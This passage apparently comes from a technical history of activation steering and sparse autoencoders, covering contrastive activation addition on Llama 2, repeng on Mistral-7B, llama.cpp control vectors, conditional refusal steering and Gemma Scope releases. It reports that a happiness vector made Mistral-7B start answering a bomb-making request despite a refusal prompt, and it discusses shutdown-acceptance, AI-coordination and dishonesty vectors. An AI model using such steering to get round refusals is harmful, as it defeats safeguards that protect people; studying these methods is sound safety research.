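| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
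| Myopic reward | 950 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because adding that vector produces replies that tell users to feel free to unplug the model, while subtracting it produces objections. The judge's instructions also assign high scores to replies that accept shutdown, so a higher score means less of a survival instinct. Turner's post lists the same vector as "shutdown acceptance".

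Subtracting the vector lowered the score for all seven behaviours, and adding it raised the score for five. AI coordination changed most, from 0.30 to 0.75. These results partly address the request for a random-vector control, because a random vector would be unlikely to shift so many scores in the intended direction.

Sycophancy, the behaviour that started the project, is an exception. Adding the vector lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.62, so adding and subtracting it both made the model choose the sycophantic answer less often. With only 50 questions, an average near 0.7 has a standard error of up to 0.065, so the drop may be partly chance, but there is no evidence in the table that the vector increases sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. The drop for myopic reward, from 0.75 to 0.73, is too small to mean much.

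The results differed when the team removed the two options from held-out questions and let the model answer freely. In the first version of the paper, Claude 2 rated 8% of the unsteered 7B model's answers as sycophantic. The share rose to 22% with the vector added and fell to 1% with it subtracted. For the final version, the team switched to GPT-4 and a scale from 0 to 10. The vectors came from single letters, so their effect on whole paragraphs is evidence that they contain more than a preference for A or B.

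The two tests also give different results for how sycophantic the unsteered model is. On one set of multiple-choice questions, it assigned an average probability of 80% to the answer that agreed with the user, while 8% of its written answers were rated sycophantic. Turner attributes the gap to the written questions being more obvious, such as whether to pretend to like a friend's dress. A multiple-choice sweep takes little compute to find a layer, but it is therefore an unreliable guide to how the model will behave in conversation.

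Using GPT-3.5 as a judge also caused problems. Many of the answers it classed as hallucinations contained stage directions such as "\*adjusts glasses\*", and Rimsky and colleagues suspected that these answers were jokes. With a coefficient of −2.5, the hallucination vector made the 7B model invent fewer facts but refuse slightly more valid questions. The 13B model's results were so erratic that Turner captioned the charts "These graphs are crazy", and he could not tell whether the method or the analysis was at fault.

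### Fine-tuning as a baseline

For the fine-tuning comparison, the team trained Llama-2-7B-chat on the same multiple-choice data for one epoch, or one pass through the dataset. One copy learned to pick the letter that matched the behaviour, and another learned to pick the other letter.

On held-out questions of the same kind, fine-tuning had a stronger effect than steering in twelve of fourteen comparisons, which covered raising and lowering each of seven behaviours. Training against refusal reduced the refusal score to 0.00, while subtracting the vector reduced it to 0.42. In models already trained towards a behaviour, adding the vector changed the score by at most 0.04.

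Steering beat fine-tuning in two cases, one of which was raising sycophancy. But the model fine-tuned to be sycophantic picked the letter of the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the test questions, which is worse than guessing. The first version of the paper had reported 95% accuracy for fine-tuning in both directions. Because the fine-tuned model failed to learn its task, this comparison can't show that steering is better than fine-tuning.

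The case for steering rests on written answers. Turner gives these percentages of sycophantic replies, as rated by Claude 2 in the earlier round of experiments:

| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Adding the vector raised sycophancy by 14 percentage points and fine-tuning raised it by 4.5. The two together raised it by 24.5, more than the sum of their separate effects, though Turner warned against generalising from one result. He explained the difference by arguing that a fine-tuned model learns nothing more from a multiple-choice question once it always picks the right letter. The steering vector comes from running the model on both letters, so it can still capture the difference in what the model was about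 to write.

The table does not settle the readers' argument about reducing sycophancy. Fine-tuning lowered the rate from 8% to 2% and steering lowered it to 1%, but both figures are too close to zero to rank the methods or to show whether they work better together. One critic also objected to training on answer letters and testing on paragraphs, since a developer who wanted to remove sycophancy would train on full answers. Turner offered to repeat the test on harder questions. The comparison shows that a vector from multiple-choice data carries over to written text better than fine-tuning on the same data does. It did not test whether steering beats well-designed fine-tuning.

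### Prompts as a baseline

The first version of the paper compared steering with few-shot prompts, which contain sample answers for the model to imitate. In the 13B model, sycophantic samples increased sycophancy more than the vector did. Non-sycophantic samples didn't reduce it and may have raised it slightly. Readers didn't find this a convincing test of prompting, because an answer that merely lacks flattery gives the model no clear pattern to copy. Panickssery agreed that she should have chosen the prompts more carefully. She added that every experiment had included a general instruction to be honest, which may have distorted the comparison.

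The final version uses system prompts, instructions that come before the conversation and tell a chat model how to behave. For sycophancy, the positive prompt was "You are an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good", and the negative one told the model to think for itself and always be truthful. Rimsky and colleagues found that a system prompt alone beat steering alone on three of the seven behaviours in the 13B model.

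That is a demanding comparison for steering, because writing one sentence requires no contrast pairs, layer sweep or access to the model's internals. The vector still has practical advantages, since a researcher can vary its strength continuously and apply it on top of a prompt. In the first version's sycophancy tests, the vector changed the score by about the same amount regardless of which few-shot prompt the model had received.

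### Side effects and stated limits

The team used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to check whether steering damaged the 7B model. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. When each of the seven vectors was added or subtracted, the average probability ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The two lowest scores came from subtracting the hallucination vector (0.57) and the sycophancy vector (0.58), the interventions a developer would most want to use. Adding the refusal vector lowered the score to 0.59.

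Differences of one or two points mean little. In the first version of the paper, the team drew five questions from each subject, and the unsteered 7B model's score ranged from 0.47 to 0.51 across rows of the table, presumably because each row used a new sample. Losses of five or six points are harder to dismiss. MMLU would also miss some kinds of damage, such as the garbled words in Panickssery's earlier answers, because it doesn't test the model's writing.

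The final TruthfulQA results are much weaker than the summer experiments had suggested. In the 13B model, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the average score from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the score to 0.57. In the 7B model, subtracting the vector raised the score by 0.01, and adding it lowered the score by 0.05. Panickssery had taken her early results as a sign that flattery and falsehood share a direction in the model. The final scores are consistent with this idea, but Rimsky and colleagues call the effect small and say the link needs more investigation.

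"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" reports that the size of the effect depends on the behaviour, and that large positive or negative coefficients often make the model much worse. In the paper's first version, a vector made from the base model had an insignificant effect on the chat model, and vice versa, so a researcher who changes models will probably need to make a new vector. That version tested only one layer at a time and left combinations of layers to future work.

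Turner adds that a vector labelled "corrigibility" may not produce the kind of corrigibility the researcher had in mind. The team had one dataset and 50 test questions for each behaviour, and later reliability studies returned to this problem. Turner also considered the method unproven in models with more than 100 billion parameters. The paper covers the 7B and 13B models, and the comparison with the 70B model came later.

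### Plain PyTorch

The team wrote its code with Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models, and plain PyTorch. They did not use TransformerLens or any other interpretability library. CAA reads one activation per prompt and adds one vector at one layer, so it needs very little of what those libraries offer. Transformers returns the residual stream between layers on request:

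```
out = model(tokens, output_hidden_states=True)
a = out.hidden_states[14][0, -1]   # after layer 13, last token
```

The list starts with the embeddings, so the output of layer 13, counted from zero, is entry 14. To add the vector during generation, a programmer can use the PyTorch hook or the wrapper module described earlier. A researcher who wanted to patch individual attention heads would have found TransformerLens more useful.

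According to Ecosyste.ms, Panickssery created the public repository on 25 September 2023, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the code. It contained the code for one set of experiments on Llama 2, so anyone steering another model had to adapt the code to that model's layers and prompt format. By June 2026, 64 people had made their own copies of the repository on GitHub. Rimsky and colleagues published the final paper in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok.

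## repeng and Mistral-7B: steering as an installable package, 2024

Rimsky and colleagues had published code for one set of experiments on Llama 2. In January 2024, the developer Theia Vogel released repeng, a Python library that turns a list of contrast pairs into a steering vector with a single command. Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to 21 January. Vogel introduced the library in a vgel.me post, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, which demonstrates steering on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model from the French company Mistral AI. Like Llama-2-7B, the model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, so its weights need about the same amount of memory.

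Vogel took the procedure, the wording of the honesty prompts and the list of facts used in them from a paper published three months earlier.

### Personas instead of answer letters

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used the title phrase to mean reading and changing the activation patterns that stand for a concept. They contrasted this with mechanistic interpretability, which starts from single neurons and the connections between them. They applied the method to honesty, emotion, power-seeking and other topics. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

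To find a direction for honesty, they told a chat model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. They then put the same statement after each instruction, as though the model had already begun to answer, and recorded the activation at the last token. They repeated this with the statement cut off after each token, reasoning that the model has to be honest or dishonest at every word it writes.

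Both prompts in a pair end with the same token, which avoids the answer-letter problem of the multiple-choice pairs. The difference comes from the instruction earlier in the prompt.

Vogel's version uses "honest" and "untruthful" as the two personas and about 300 short facts from the paper's code. The script cuts each fact after every token from the first until six tokens before the end, so that the model always has something left to complete. A 14-token fact gives eight pairs, and 300 such facts would give 2,400. The cuts of one fact overlap almost entirely, so the 2,400 pairs are not independent examples.

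The same facts can be reused for other concepts, so to make a new vector a user mainly has to write two opposing phrases, such as "high on psychedelic drugs" and "sober from psychedelic drugs". Rimsky and colleagues needed hundreds of multiple-choice questions for each behaviour, so the templates save far more work than the library's code does.

### One principal component per layer

For each layer, repeng takes the usual differences within pairs but doesn't average them. Like Zou and colleagues, Vogel uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. For differences dᵢ with mean d̄, the first principal component is the vector

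v = argmax Σ [v · (dᵢ − d̄)]², with v of length one

PCA first subtracts d̄, the difference in means, so it captures only how the pairs differ from one another, which may have nothing to do with the concept.

Suppose, for example, that each activation has two numbers, the first tracking honesty and the second tracking something irrelevant, and that two pairs give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their mean, (4, 0), points exactly along honesty. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the principal component points along the irrelevant number.

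Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by reversing the sign of every other difference. The two differences become (4, 1) and (−4, 1), with a mean of (0, 1). Subtracting the mean leaves (4, 0) and (−4, 0), so the principal component now points along honesty.

repeng's default method, `pca_diff`, fits PCA to the plain differences, according to bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, an undated post by a user of the library. It can still find a useful direction. The likely reason is that the gap between the two personas is much wider in some pairs than in others, which spreads the differences out along the concept itself. When bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") and changed only the negative one, this failed completely. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the main direction of variation among the negative prompts alone, meaning that the two were the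 same direction. Vectors made from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference in means.

bamdad also found that identical data could produce a different vector on each run, because the PCA routine uses random numbers without a fixed starting value. For weak or abstract concepts, the similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. These are one person's measurements, and bamdad makes no claim about repeng's ordinary use, where both prompts vary. The effect of subtracting the mean follows from the formula, though. Safety CLI's *Repeng*, a copy of the library's change log, shows that version 0.3.1 added an option called `pca_center`, described as more accurate, and kept `pca_diff` as the default.

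PCA also doesn't determine the vector's sign. If v is the direction of greatest variation, so is −v, and the calculation doesn't show which one points toward honesty. Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to check the direction and flip the vector if necessary, so a method they otherwise call unsupervised needs labels for this step. A difference in means has a fixed sign because it is always the positive mean minus the negative mean. It also keeps the size of the gap between the two groups, while a principal component always has length one.

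PCA can also pick up a superficial feature that the examples in a small sample happen to share. Zou and colleagues typically used 5 to 128 pairs and reported that this made a small fraction of their runs do much worse than average.

"Representation Engineering" describes a fixed vector as a fairly weak tool for steering, because it pushes every input in the same direction. The paper's stronger method runs the model on each new input under two contrasting instructions and uses the difference between the runs as the vector for that input. This requires extra computation for every answer. Vogel's repeng package uses the fixed vector, which a user can compute once and save.

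### Sixty-eight seconds

Vogel printed the log for the honesty vector. The forward passes took 48 seconds and fitting PCA at 31 layers took 20. The post doesn't name the GPU. Once the pairs exist, the user needs only a few lines:

```
model = ControlModel(base_model, list(range(-5, -18, -1)))
honesty = ControlVector.train(model, tokenizer, pairs)
model.set_control(honesty, -1.5)
```

The first line wraps the model and chooses the layers to steer, counted from the end. In a 32-layer model these are layers 15 to 27, so the library adds 13 vectors, one per layer, each with its own direction. Vogel calls the whole set a control vector. With a coefficient of 2, each addition has length 2, and if all 13 pointed the same way they would sum to a push of length 26. A coefficient of 2 in repeng is therefore a different quantity than in the Llama 2 experiments, which changed one layer. The script fixes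 the layers in advance, without a layer sweep.

Vogel tested the vector on a question from Zou and colleagues about what to tell your boss when you are late for work after a late party and don't want to lose your job.

| Coefficient | Mistral-7B's answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | The sky was green today, and the pencil in my pocket is a secret weapon |
| −1.5 | The party was a work event, and I stayed late to finish important projects |
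| −0.3 | I stayed out later than planned at a social gathering |
| 0 | I stayed up late because of "unforeseen circumstances" |
| 2 | I would be honest, explain the situation and apologise |
| 3 | A global pandemic has caused a global pandemic, over and over |

The usable range of steering strengths is narrow. The answer at −1.5 is a plausible lie, but the one at −2 is absurd. At 3 the text collapses into repetition, even though Vogel had turned on a repetition penalty.

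In the middle of the table, honesty doesn't rise steadily with the coefficient. At −0.3, a slight push towards dishonesty, the model's reply discloses the social gathering. Without steering, the reply cites unforeseen circumstances instead, and at 2 it praises honesty without mentioning the party.

### What the examples can support

Willison (2024) called Vogel's examples "very convincing" in *Representation Engineering*, a short entry on a widely read programming blog. Readers could judge the examples only by eye, as Vogel had. Vogel's post shows most of the vectors with a single prompt and one answer per setting. Vogel did not score a held-out set of questions, compare the vectors with random ones or measure whether steering damaged the model in other ways. Rimsky and colleagues had used held-out questions and checked for damage.

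Some of the examples suggest that the vectors contain more than their names imply. Vogel built a "self-aware" vector from instructions to talk with deep self-knowledge or with none. With the vector added, Mistral-7B described itself as an AI system designed to understand human emotions. Vogel concluded that the vector was entangled with emotion, and she could not find a version that wasn't. Mentioning mindfulness in the template made the model talk like a therapist. The vector includes whatever the model associates with the phrase in the template, and PCA cannot separate those associations from the intended trait.

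A "left-wing" vector had a cruder effect. When asked who it was, the steered model called itself "a systemic oppression and inequality distributional wealth exploiter". The phrase strings together words from left-wing writing without expressing a left-wing opinion, so the vector may mostly have made such words more likely.

Vogel raised this question with the honesty vector, which was made by asking the model to be honest or untruthful itself. Vogel had the model judge whether a person who asks how to avoid prison has honest intentions. It said yes with the vector added and no with the vector subtracted. The vector therefore seems to represent something like honesty in anyone, not just in the model, which would make it a poor tool for studying whether a model lies.

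Prompting reproduced some of the effects. When Vogel removed the vector and prefaced the question about the boss with an instruction to pretend to be untruthful, the model invented a family emergency, a lie much like the one it told with the vector at −1.5. On vgel.me, Vogel presents adjustable strength as the advantage of steering, since it is unclear how to word a prompt for 30% less honesty. Systematic comparisons with prompting came later.

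The post also contains two safety demonstrations. A happiness vector with a coefficient of 1.4 made Mistral-7B begin to answer a request for bomb-making instructions, despite a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests. Vogel noted that Mistral-7B had less safety training than GPT-4 and that there were many other ways around its refusals. In the second demonstration, a car-dealership vector kept the model on topic. Asked to name the seventh planet on the pretext that the question was about cars, the model named the seventh car in an inventory that does not exist. Vogel argued that users would find it very hard to talk a model out of a control vector because the vector acts on every token, but this one example is little evidence for that claim.

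*A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, 2024), an International Conference on Machine Learning paper, soon measured such effects on the same model. It plotted how likely answers from Mistral-7B and Llama-2-chat were to be truthful, compliant, humorous or creative as the steering changed, with vectors in 8, 16, 24 or all 32 layers.

### Control vectors in llama.cpp

repeng itself runs the 16-bit model in PyTorch, but many people who run models at home use llama.cpp, a free program that runs quantised models on ordinary computers, with or without a GPU. It reads them from files in a format called GGUF.

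Version 0.2.0 of repeng added the `export_gguf` command, which saves a control vector as a GGUF file. The file contains one direction per layer, stored at 32 bits per number. For Mistral-7B, it takes up 31 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, or about 508 KB, compared with roughly 3.5 GB for the 4-bit model. A person can therefore make a vector on a rented GPU, or download somebody else's, and use it on a laptop. In repeng's documentation, Vogel writes that an exported vector works with any quantised version of the model, but gives no measurements of whether it works equally well. The library could not make vectors for mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral.

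llama.cpp gained the matching feature in the first half of 2024. The change, llama.cpp's *llama : add support for control vectors*, carries no date in surviving copies of the code, but it came before 15 June 2024, when the developers added a tool that builds on it. It introduced three options for the command that starts the program. `--control-vector` loads a vector at normal strength, `--control-vector-scaled` also takes a coefficient, and `--control-vector-layer-range` limits the layers. If the user names several vectors, the program multiplies each by its coefficient, sums them and adds the total to the output of every layer in the range. Someone can thus combine "honest" at 1 with "happy" at 0.5 without writing any code.

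In June 2024, llama.cpp added *cvector-generator*, which makes steering vectors directly from GGUF models, so users no longer needed PyTorch or repeng. It can run on a CPU. Ten days later, the developers added a "mean vector" method.

llama.cpp added support for other model families gradually. The original code checks that the vector is the right size for the model, but each family's own code has to add it to the activations. If a family's code lacked that step, llama.cpp would apparently load the vector without an error and produce unsteered text. A later change added the step for Command R, Qwen2 and other models, but gaps remained until at least the release that covered Qwen3.5.

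Changing a vector's strength was also clumsy for people who ran llama.cpp as a server. In a feature request listed on Good First Issue, a user who steered creative writing with several vectors described building a web page with a slider for each one. The server read the coefficients only at startup, so the user had to restart it each time they moved a slider.

### A general interface for Hugging Face models

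repeng wraps a model's layers in objects of its own, as the published code for the Llama 2 experiments did. The developers of another package, steering-vectors, avoided this. In Steering Vectors' *About* page they point to the work of writing wrappers for every model and to the surprises that a changed architecture can cause for users who don't know about it. Their library attaches PyTorch hooks instead and works out the names of the layers by itself. It handles GPT, LLaMA, Gemma, Mistral, Pythia and most other models on Hugging Face, and a user can supply the layer names for a model that it doesn't recognise.

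```
vec = train_steering_vector(model, tokenizer, pairs)
with vec.apply(model):
    answer = model.generate(**question)
```

The package removes the hooks when the indented block ends. By default, it records the last token's activation and computes the vector as a difference in means. Steering Vectors' *Advanced usage* page also covers PCA and logistic regression, and a researcher can compare the three methods by changing one argument. Researchers can also apply the vector to attention or MLP outputs, or only to tokens after a chosen position, such as the model's reply.

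The package offers a second kind of intervention, ablation, which removes a direction from the activations instead of adding to it:

h′ = h − (h · v / |v|²) v

The amount removed depends on how much of v the activation already contains, so there is no coefficient to tune. A third option first removes v from the activation and then adds it at a set strength, so every token ends up with the same amount. With ordinary addition, tokens that started with more of v still have more afterwards.

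### Steering only when a condition is met

A refusal vector made with any of these tools acts on every prompt. When researchers at IBM and the University of Pennsylvania added one to the small chat model Qwen 1.5 Chat (1.8 billion parameters), the model refused even to name two countries that use the euro. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) solved this with a second vector that determines when the first is applied. IBM released the code as the activation-steering package.

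The switch, which they call a condition vector c, represents a type of prompt, such as harmful requests or questions about legal advice. The other vector, v, produces the refusal:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity. The function f equals 1 if the similarity passes a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Once a prompt triggers the condition, the program adds the refusal vector in all later forward passes. Replacing c with −c leaves proj_c h unchanged, so the ambiguous sign of a principal component doesn't affect whether the condition triggers, though it still matters for v.

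Lee and colleagues also use PCA, but they subtract the mean activation of all examples and then run PCA on the positive and negative activations themselves. This keeps the gap between the two groups in the data, which avoids the problem with plain differences.

The switch takes more preparation than one of Vogel's personas. For the refusal vector, the team combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings for refusals or compliant answers, which gave 10,000 pairs. For the condition "harmful", they had a language model write 4,050 prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and matched each with a harmless instruction. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether the similarity should lie above or below it, but chose the refusal vector's layers and strength by hand. Most of their experiments still take less than an hour to repeat, and most of that time goes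 to the grid search.

Users can join conditions with "or", so that a model refuses both adult content and social stereotypes. They can also reverse a condition, so that a model refuses everything except questions about legal advice. With the harmfulness condition in place, the small Qwen model still refused to write a story that romanticises suicide. It also answered the question about the euro again, though it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

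## Gemma and the released sparse autoencoders, 2024 to 2026

Researchers built every steering vector described so far from examples they chose, whether two words, a set of multiple-choice questions or a pair of personas. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits a model's activations into thousands of directions, called features, without anyone specifying in advance what they should represent. Many features track something recognisable, such as Chinese text or the word "parameter". Adding a feature's direction to the residual stream steers the model.

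Training SAEs takes far more compute than subtracting activations, so individual researchers mostly use ones that others have published. In August 2024, Google DeepMind published a large set for Gemma 2, part of Google's family of open-weight models. Gemma 2 has base and chat models in three sizes, with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smallest has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, and its 2.6 billion parameters take up 5.2 GB at 16 bits. The 9B model takes up about 18 GB, so it fits on the 24 GB card used in Turner's GPT-2 experiments.

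### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values f(x), and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define them as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

For the smallest Gemma 2 SAEs, x has 2,304 numbers and f(x) has 16,384. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, dᵢ, scaled to length one. The feature's value fᵢ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction x̂.

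The function σ sets most of the values to zero. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Each feature has its own threshold, learned during training. Another common type of SAE, the TopK SAE, keeps only the K largest values for each token.

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over ordinary text, collect its activations and adjust the SAE to reduce the loss

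L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of nonzero features multiplied by a penalty λ. A larger λ gives fewer nonzero features and a worse reconstruction. The language model's weights don't change.

Sparse autoencoders rely on the superposition hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, but only a few at any one token. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) describes this hypothesis as a useful framework but acknowledges counterexamples.

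A small example shows what the penalty does. The stream has two numbers, and the SAE has three features with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of each direction with the activation, without biases, and every threshold is 4. For the activation x = (3.08, 3.94), the dot products are 3.08, 3.94 and 5. Only the third exceeds the threshold, so the feature values are f = (0, 0, 5) and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

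The squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. Features 1 and 2 could together rebuild the activation exactly, but the loss would be 0.2 because both features would be active. Training therefore tends to give a frequent combination its own direction.

### From a feature to a steering vector

To steer with a feature, a researcher takes its column of the decoder and uses it like any other steering vector:

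h′ = h + αdᵢ

In the example, adding feature 3 with α = 2 moves the stream from (3.08, 3.94) to (4.28, 5.54) and the feature's value from 5 to 7. It also raises the values of features 1 and 2 above their thresholds, because the three directions overlap. In a real SAE, 16,384 directions can't all be at right angles in 2,304 dimensions, so adding one feature can change the values of others.

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value c, whatever its value was before:

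h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ

For this method, Lieberum and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Clamping feature 3 at 10 adds 5d₃ and gives (6.08, 7.94). Clamping it at 0 subtracts 5d₃ and leaves (0.08, −0.06), the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Like the remove-then-add option in the steering-vectors package, clamping is meant to produce the same value at every token.

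Addition needs only the 2,304 numbers of dᵢ (9 KB), so the user can delete the rest of the SAE. Clamping with a JumpReLU SAE also needs the feature's encoder row, bias and threshold. Clamping with a TopK SAE needs the whole encoder, because a feature is kept only if its value is among the K largest.

### What Google spent and what a user downloads

Gemma Scope covers the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer of the two smaller base models. For the largest model and the chat model, it covers only the residual stream at three layers.

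| Gemma 2 model | Layers covered | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base | all 26 | 16,384 or 65,536, and about 1 million at three layers |
| 9B base | all 42 | 16,384 or 131,072, and about 1 million at three layers |
| 27B base | 3 of 46 | 131,072 |
| 9B chat | 3 of 42 | 16,384 or 131,072 |

The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, though many of the features probably overlap. The total is more than 2,000 SAEs, including the versions with different sparsity.

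Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a fifth of that compute is 6.3 × 10²² operations, which would take one A100 almost 17 years at the speed assumed earlier.

The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The activations for eight billion tokens at a single point in the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once, and it let the team retrain SAEs with different settings.

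A user who wants one SAE needs only a small fraction of these resources. The smallest for Gemma 2 2B has two matrices of 16,384 × 2,304 numbers, which take up 302 MB at 32 bits. The Hugging Face user nev offers a compressed copy of 44.2 MB in *compressed-gemma-scope*. The widest SAEs have about a million features. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE of that width has 4.8 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model, and takes up 19.3 GB. Switching to 16 bits halves that size, and Lieberum's team found that it made a negligible difference to the reconstruction.

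An individual could train a single small SAE. Lieberum's team used four billion tokens for each of their smallest ones. By the same arithmetic, an A100 would need about two days to run Gemma 2 2B over that much text and about four hours to train the SAE, not counting repeated runs to find good settings. Covering every layer of several models takes much more compute.

### Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and the releases of 2026

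In October 2024, He's team at Fudan University in Shanghai and two partner institutes released Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs for the base model Llama-3.1-8B. The set covers four positions in each of the 32 layers, with two SAEs at each position, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000. At one of the four positions, the SAEs are transcoders, a variant that predicts an MLP's output from its input. An SAE of the smaller width takes up about 0.5 GB at 16 bits.

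Wider SAEs capture finer distinctions. He et al. found a feature for Brexit in a wide SAE, while the closest match in the narrower ones was a general feature for historical movements. A researcher who wants to steer towards a specific topic may therefore find a feature for it only in a wider SAE.

In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* presented SAEs that the company was already using in its commercial steering service.

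Google DeepMind released its second set of SAEs on 19 December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four layers per model also have residual-stream SAEs with a million features. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), puts the storage at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times that of the first release, and the total number of trained parameters at over a trillion.

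The second release also covers the chat versions of all five models. McDougall's team started from the base-model SAEs and trained them further on conversations. They took users' prompts from two public datasets and generated the answers with the Gemma models. Because each chat SAE starts as a copy of a base one, researchers can compare the two directly.

In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope*, a set of SAEs for every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. In June, He, Wang and colleagues (not the Llama Scope group) released SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. *REINS-SAE* provides the SAEs from a 2026 conference paper on steering Qwen3.5 models towards refusal.

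Some releases came from individuals or very small projects. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* provides SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma-4-31B, with 43,008 features each, and labels 50 features per layer, about 0.1% of the total. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* covers every layer of a small Gemma 4 chat model and went online layer by layer as training progressed.

Such projects usually train on much less text than Google did. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* reports training its single SAE on 200 million tokens, a twentieth of the minimum used in Gemma Scope. It compares this SAE with an earlier Qwen3.5 SAE trained on only 50 million.

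### SAELens and Neuronpedia

SAELens is a Python library for loading and training SAEs. Its code is in the GitHub account of Joseph Bloom, who also maintained TransformerLens. Loading an SAE takes one command, here adapted from Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one of the chat models:

```
from sae_lens import SAE

sae, cfg, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release = "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post",
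    sae_id = "layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium")
d = sae.W_dec[2878]     # direction of feature 2878
```

SAELens stores the directions as rows, so the last line selects a row instead of a column. The vector `d` then goes into the same steering hook as a difference-in-means vector. The SAE's name specifies its layer, width and sparsity. Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and medium sparsity (30 to 60 features active at a time).

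To train an SAE, researchers choose its type and supply a model and text. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used SAELens to train comparison SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B on about 50 million tokens, in 12,207 steps. A newsletter on Neuronpedia lists guides to several newer types, including the Matryoshka SAE. In this type, the first few features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on. This encourages the SAE to keep general concepts as well as specialised ones.

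Neuronpedia is a website where users can look up features. Each feature has a page with machine-written labels and a list of similar features, and users can ask a language model to write another label. The site hosts SAEs from Google, OpenAI, EleutherAI and the Fudan team, and users can steer some of the models from the browser. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* recommended Neuronpedia for exploring Gemma 2's features without writing code.

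Neuronpedia gives people without suitable hardware access to large models. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demo shows safety-related features in the 27B chat model, whose weights alone take up about 54 GB at 16 bits. A researcher can look for a promising feature there before renting a GPU for a proper experiment.

### Choosing a direction from a catalogue

With a labelled SAE, a researcher can search for a concept, take the matching direction and test it without writing contrast pairs. Google DeepMind gave an example in its announcement, using a question about the model's preferences. Without steering, the model generated a reply denying that it had feelings. With "pirate" features active, it generated one giving plundering for treasure as its favourite activity.

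*Qwen-Scope* describes a way to find a feature by starting from a model's mistake instead of a label. A Qwen3 model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by how strongly they fired on that answer and found one for Chinese text, number 6159, near the top. When they suppressed it during generation, the model answered in English only. The method needed one bad answer, whereas computing a difference in means would have required a set of English and Chinese examples.

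In their second case, the team asked a model to continue a story in modern Chinese and added feature 36398, which represents classical Chinese. The continuation switched to a classical literary style but still followed the story.

Both cases show that a single feature can have the effect its label suggests. But the Qwen team shows only one output for each, without a success rate over many prompts or a check for damage to other abilities. Language is also easier to recognise than a trait such as sycophancy, since a reader can see at once whether the text is in Chinese. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, had already ranked feature steering below simple baselines.

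A search can also return too many candidates. He and colleagues started with a feature for historical events that harmed humanity and looked up its 24 nearest neighbours in a wider SAE. All of them concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar events. A researcher who wanted a "disaster" vector would have to test or combine several, so the catalogue would save less work than intended.

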